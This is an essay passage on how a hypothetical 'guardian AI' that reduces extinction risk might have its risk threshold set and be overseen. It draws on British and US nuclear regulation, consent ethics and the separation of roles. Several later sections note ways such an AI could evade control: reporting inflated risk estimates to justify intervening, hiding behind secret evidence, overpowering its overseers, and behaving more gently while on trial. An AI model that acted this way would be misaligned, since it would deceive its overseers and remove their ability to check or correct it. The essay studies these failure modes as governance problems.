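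The consultation had limits. HSE chose its figures before asking anyone about them, and they changed little afterwards, apart from the stricter benchmark for new stations that Barnes prompted. At Sizewell, the government had refused to pay objectors' costs, although the developer was a state-owned electricity board with far more money than any of them.

The way HSE was overseen deserves copying. Its parent body, the Health and Safety Commission, included members representing employers, workers, local authorities and the public. The Commission oversaw general policy, but the law barred it from instructing HSE in any particular licensing case, so its members could influence the standard without using it to favour or punish one plant.

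### What Congress left undefined

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Congress did not define the phrase and left the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to decide what it meant in practice. In 1956 the Commission told Congress that reactor designers should reduce the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum", which was no more specific. According to the NRC's history, regulators in those years did not directly address how safe was safe enough or quantify the residual risk they were accepting.

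Experts proposed the first numbers. In 1973 the Commission's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, defining "serious" by the radiation dose the accident could cause. Three years later, the advisory committee on reactor safety gave Congress the same frequency for a different event, an accident about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

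In its 1980 draft, the committee treated the choice of criteria as a mainly social and political task. Its members, mostly engineers and scientists, offered the draft as a starting point for discussion. The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a proposal for comment in 1982, revised it in 1983 and tested it for two years without using the goals in licensing decisions. Five commissioners, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, adopted the final version in 1986.

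The public could comment but had no vote. People could also go to court, and in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. Elected politicians kept considerable influence too, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA.

### Britain reopens the question

The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, led by the economist John Fingleton, concluded that government, rather than individual regulators, must define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector. Whether a risk is tolerable depends on how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power, and the taskforce thought elected ministers should make that judgement. Regulators had been making it themselves because successive governments had failed to give clear guidance.

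The taskforce also argued that regulators cannot take wider benefits into account in individual decisions. One reactor at Hinkley Point C should generate about 12 terawatt-hours a year, enough to avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon from burning gas. An inspector deciding whether to require another filter has no way to count this benefit. Incentives make the problem worse, because regulators are blamed for accidents but can't be rewarded for success, and they are rarely blamed when a power station is never built.

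The taskforce wanted ministers to review the definition periodically. It also wanted them to direct regulators to treat broadly acceptable risks as already meeting the ALARP duty, unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to.

This is a good argument for giving the decision to someone who can weigh both sides, but ministers are not neutral either. The taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone complain that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives and played down safety risks.

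In its March 2026 response, the UK government referred the question back to experts. It promised an independent advisory panel that would define the terms for the nuclear sector by June but could not revise the legal dose limits, the linear model of radiation risk or the tolerability framework itself. Ministers would take further action if they thought the panel's work did not achieve what the taskforce intended. The panel can therefore give independent advice, but it does not have final authority over the number.

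Lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers soon raised the issue of independence. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) notes that Parliament placed nuclear regulators at arm's length from ministers to protect safety decisions from political and economic pressure. Several regulators with different duties also keep some check on each other, and a single body under clearer ministerial direction would remove that check. The chambers accepted that the existing system was slow and complicated. But if ministers describe caution as inefficiency, they change the baseline everyone uses to judge what is proportionate.

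No definition had appeared by the end of June. On 27 July, ONR (2026) opened a consultation on its revised assessment principles while still waiting for the panel's findings. Inspectors currently stop pressing for lower doses to people outside a site once the dose falls to 0.02 millisieverts a year, and ONR proposed raising that level to 0.1. The corresponding annual risk of fatal cancer would rise from 1 in a million to 5 in a million.

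ONR's reasons were the doses around existing and planned sites, the accuracy of dose measurements, and the legal duty to restrict exposure. These are sensible reasons, but they don't show that the public will tolerate five times the risk. None of the consultation's 31 questions asks people directly what risk they would tolerate. To try to prevent another drift, ONR renamed its "objectives" as "Regulatory Focus Levels" and said that companies should not treat them as targets.

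At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress had found some key clarifications, including on risk definitions, to be over 90 days late. The Centre also found that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress.

The push to change the culture moved faster. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a member of the taskforce told MPs that the Chancellor had asked all nuclear organisations how they would increase their "risk appetite within the law". ONR's chief executive replied that the regulator could speed up projects while remaining "unwavering on safety", according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). In November, industry and regulators sent their first collective reply, according to nuclear-news'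 *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026). A joint letter makes it harder for outsiders to tell the regulators' judgement from the industry's, although regulators do have to talk to the companies they inspect.

### When may anyone impose a risk?

Almost everything people do puts somebody else at some risk. *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012), by Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, surveys attempts to say when this is permissible. An absolute right not to face a risk without consenting to it would rule out driving. Counting only total costs and benefits would let a majority shift its risks onto a few people whenever the benefits were greater. Philosophers have proposed many positions between these two, and all of them have serious difficulties.

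The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a criterion for when people may expose others to risk in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Each person starts with a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. You may endanger me a little by driving because I may do the same to you, and we both gain from being able to drive. A benefit that goes entirely to other people doesn't justify the exposure, however large.

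Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher who has written extensively on nuclear waste, puts more weight on actual consent, using a standard borrowed from medicine. The people imposing a risk must disclose it, and the people exposed must be competent to judge it, must understand it and must accept it voluntarily. She points out that those who most need this protection, such as poor workers in dangerous jobs, are often the least able to refuse the risk.

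Nuclear regulators do not meet Shrader-Frechette's standard, because they never ask each neighbour of a plant for permission. Instead, they publish their reasons, take comments, claim that the people exposed benefit, answer to the courts, send independent inspectors and revise the rules. A guardian AI would need some version of each of these substitutes.

### One threshold for the whole world

Hansson's test is the easiest for a guardian to pass. In an earlier example, a guardian cut the total risk of catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 a year to 1.2 in 10,000, including the risk from its own errors. Everyone would be less likely to die in a catastrophe, so the risk the guardian adds would be part of an exchange that benefits everybody. Its other burdens would be spread much less evenly. A virologist might lose a career while a farmer noticed nothing, and false accusations could fall mainly on groups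 the guardian had learned to suspect. Hansson's criterion requires the whole system to be fair, so lowering everyone's risk of death would not excuse these unequal burdens.

Consultation is harder because no world legislature exists and nations tolerate different levels of risk. The Dutch and British limits on individual risk differ by a factor of 100, which is possible because each country regulates its own plants. But all countries share the same probability of human extinction. If any one country can demand that the guardian act, the strictest country sets the threshold for everyone, whereas the most lenient country sets it if all must agree before the guardian acts.

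Voting doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on who gets a vote. Suppose that 60 small countries with a tenth of the world's population want a threshold of 1 in a million, and 40 large countries with the rest want 1 in 10,000. The threshold would be 1 in a million if each country had one vote, but 1 in 10,000 if each person did, assuming that people agree with their governments.

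Suppose people vote only on the threshold, and each voter likes a number less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median favourite then beats or ties with any alternative in a majority vote. If the rule is to take the median, a country that wants 1 in a million gains nothing by demanding 1 in a trillion. When people vote on surveillance, curfews and the threshold together, there is generally no option that beats or ties with every other, so it would help to settle the limits on the guardian's methods separately.

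Treaties are the usual way to make rules without a world government, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. Nearly every country belongs to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built nuclear weapons. The treaty also lets members withdraw at three months' notice. A guardian AI whose threshold was set by treaty would have to either leave non-members alone, which might defeat its purpose, or act against people whose governments had refused to join.

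Representative panels could include people whom diplomats don't speak for. In 2021 the Global Assembly chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss the climate crisis, and presented their conclusions at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Such a panel could spend months considering what a 1 in a million chance means, which few voters or ministers would do. It couldn't bind anyone, and 100 people can't represent every minority that a guardian AI might harm.

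### Future people and people who cannot leave

Future people can't vote, comment or sit on a panel. One common reply is hypothetical consent, which holds that a threshold is legitimate if reasonable people would have agreed to it without knowing when or where they would live. This test at least requires the threshold's designers to consider both a future cut short by a catastrophe and one spent under a guardian that nobody can remove.

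Asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society doesn't produce a number. The economist John Harsanyi thought such people would maximize average welfare, while the philosopher John Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. On Harsanyi's view, they might accept a harsh guardian for a small gain in average prospects, while on Rawls's they might refuse because of the harm to those it wrongly detained. As the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected, a hypothetical contract isn't a contract. It may help to show that an arrangement is fair, but not that anybody agreed to it.

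An official can speak for future people in a limited way. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies and can review how they consider long-term effects. A similar official for a guardian AI could argue against both excessive risk and permanent controls.

For people now alive, having no way to leave weakens even tacit consent. In 1748 David Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant consents to a government by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority, though he could leave only by leaping into the ocean. There were other countries in the peasant's world, but people under a worldwide guardian would have nowhere else to go, so staying would be no evidence of consent.

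Finnish law provides a stronger form of consent to an ordinary hazard by letting a municipality veto a nuclear facility in its area. Eurajoki, for example, agreed to host a deep repository for spent fuel. The veto is workable because the developer can look for another site, but one town's veto of a guardian AI would deny everyone else the AI's protection.

### Reasons that nobody can publish

A regulator can usually explain why a reactor needs a stronger pump, but a guardian that explained why it had closed a laboratory might have to describe how to make the virus it feared. It would need secrecy most in the cases where people had most reason to question it, and a mistaken or dishonest guardian could cite the same danger to avoid explaining itself.

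In some British national security cases, a lawyer with security clearance, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues for the person affected. The advocate generally can't discuss the evidence with that person after seeing it, so this is a poor substitute for an open hearing, but much better than taking the government's word. A guardian AI could likewise be required to show its evidence to a small court with its own scientists.

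Timing is another difficulty. A company can appeal before it spends money on a new filter, but a guardian may have only hours to stop a release. It could seal a laboratory for a few days, then reopen it unless the court confirmed the order. That would protect people against mistakes the guardian can undo. An appeal can't reverse a death, so the limits on the guardian's methods would have to rule out some actions in advance.

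### Keeping the roles apart

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to the NRC. In 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency similarly belonged to the ministry that promoted the industry. After Fukushima, an investigation for Japan's parliament blamed the accident on collusion between government, regulators and the operator, and the country set up a separate regulator in 2012. Some people warned the British taskforce that ONR might lose independence if it reported to the energy department, but the taskforce made no recommendation on this.

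A guardian could end up combining more roles than any of these bodies did:

| Role | British reactor | Guardian without separation | Possible separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the tolerable level | Regulator, with growing influence from ministers | Guardian, if it can interpret or change its own goal | Outside body that owns the number |
| Estimates the risk | Operator | Guardian | Several teams with their own models and data |
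| Checks the estimate | ONR | Guardian | Inspectors who do not depend on the guardian |
| Acts to reduce the risk | Operator | Guardian | Guardian, within fixed limits |
| Hears complaints | Courts | Nobody | Court that can suspend the guardian's orders |

Britain's monetary policy already works this way. The Chancellor sets a target for inflation, the Office for National Statistics measures it, and the Bank of England changes interest rates to meet the target. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to write an open letter explaining why. The Bank can't claim success by changing the target or publishing its own inflation figure.

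The comparison fails on measurement, because statisticians can collect thousands of prices every month but no one can observe the yearly probability of extinction. An outside body that set the threshold but accepted the guardian's estimate of risk would control very little, because the guardian could keep intervening by reporting a higher estimate. The body would also need to set the method of estimation, including how to define catastrophe and treat uncertainty.

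The body that sets the number would also need a way to enforce its decisions. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation can shut a reactor down, and ministers can replace its leaders. Separating the roles on paper would achieve nothing if a guardian were powerful enough to ignore its overseers. But overseers who could always stop it would control the most powerful system in the world, and they would need oversight themselves.

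### Having no guardian is also a choice

Requiring everyone's consent before switching on a guardian favours the existing situation, to which hardly anyone consented either. If the risk from sources other than the guardian is 2 in 1,000 a year, expected deaths are about 16 million a year. The people who create that risk, by engineering viruses or building dangerous AI, do not get everyone's consent first. If imposing a risk without consent is always wrong, they are doing wrong too, and blocking a guardian protects them.

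This argument rebuts the view that inaction is neutral, but it gives weaker support to any particular guardian, because there are other ways to reduce the risk. People could develop better vaccines, inspect laboratories more strictly and agree treaties on AI, all of which give less power to a single system. Many philosophers also think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which would make those who launch a guardian especially responsible for whatever it did. And anyone seeking emergency powers can claim that the danger is too great to wait for permission. That claim becomes more convincing as the outside risk rises, which is a reason to have someone other than the guardian's builders estimate that risk.

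### Fixed numbers and changing politics

Some ability to revise the threshold seems essential, because its first version will probably be wrong. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which in effect set a fixed limit of zero by banning any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. As laboratories learned to detect far smaller traces, the ban came to cover pesticide residues with tiny estimated risks, and in 1996 Congress removed those residues from its scope. If a guardian AI had an unchangeable limit of zero, no legislature could make a similar correction.

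But a number that is easy to change will change with politics. Britain's regulators tightened their dose targets in 2006 without new evidence of harm, and in 2026 ONR proposed loosening some of them under pressure from ministers. Rachel Reeves sent the letter asking the industry to rethink its approach to risk, but John Healey was Chancellor when the replies were due six months later. Changes of government are normal in a democracy, but a threshold for human extinction shouldn't depend on who holds office.

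A stricter limit for a reactor is clearly the cautious choice because it means less risk from the plant, but a stricter threshold for a guardian AI means more intervention. Someone who wanted to control a population could lower the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion and present the change as extra safety. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous technology would try to raise it. If the threshold were hard to move in only one direction, the guardian would therefore be open to one of these abuses.

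One remedy is to make every change slow. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A guardian's overseers could adopt a similar rule, review the threshold on fixed dates, and publish the evidence for any change and the objections to it. The limits on the guardian's methods would need separate protection, so that a lower threshold could not authorize harsher measures. There would still need to be a quick way to suspend the guardian entirely if it malfunctions.

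The NRC's two-year trial could be a model for choosing the first number. Before it had any power, a guardian could publish the interventions it would make at thresholds of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Most people have no considered opinion about the difference between those probabilities, but they could say what they thought of closing 20 laboratories, closing 2,000, or searching every home. However, at an outside risk of 2 in 1,000 a year, waiting two years would carry a 0.4 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a guardian that knew it was on trial might propose gentler measures than it would later take.
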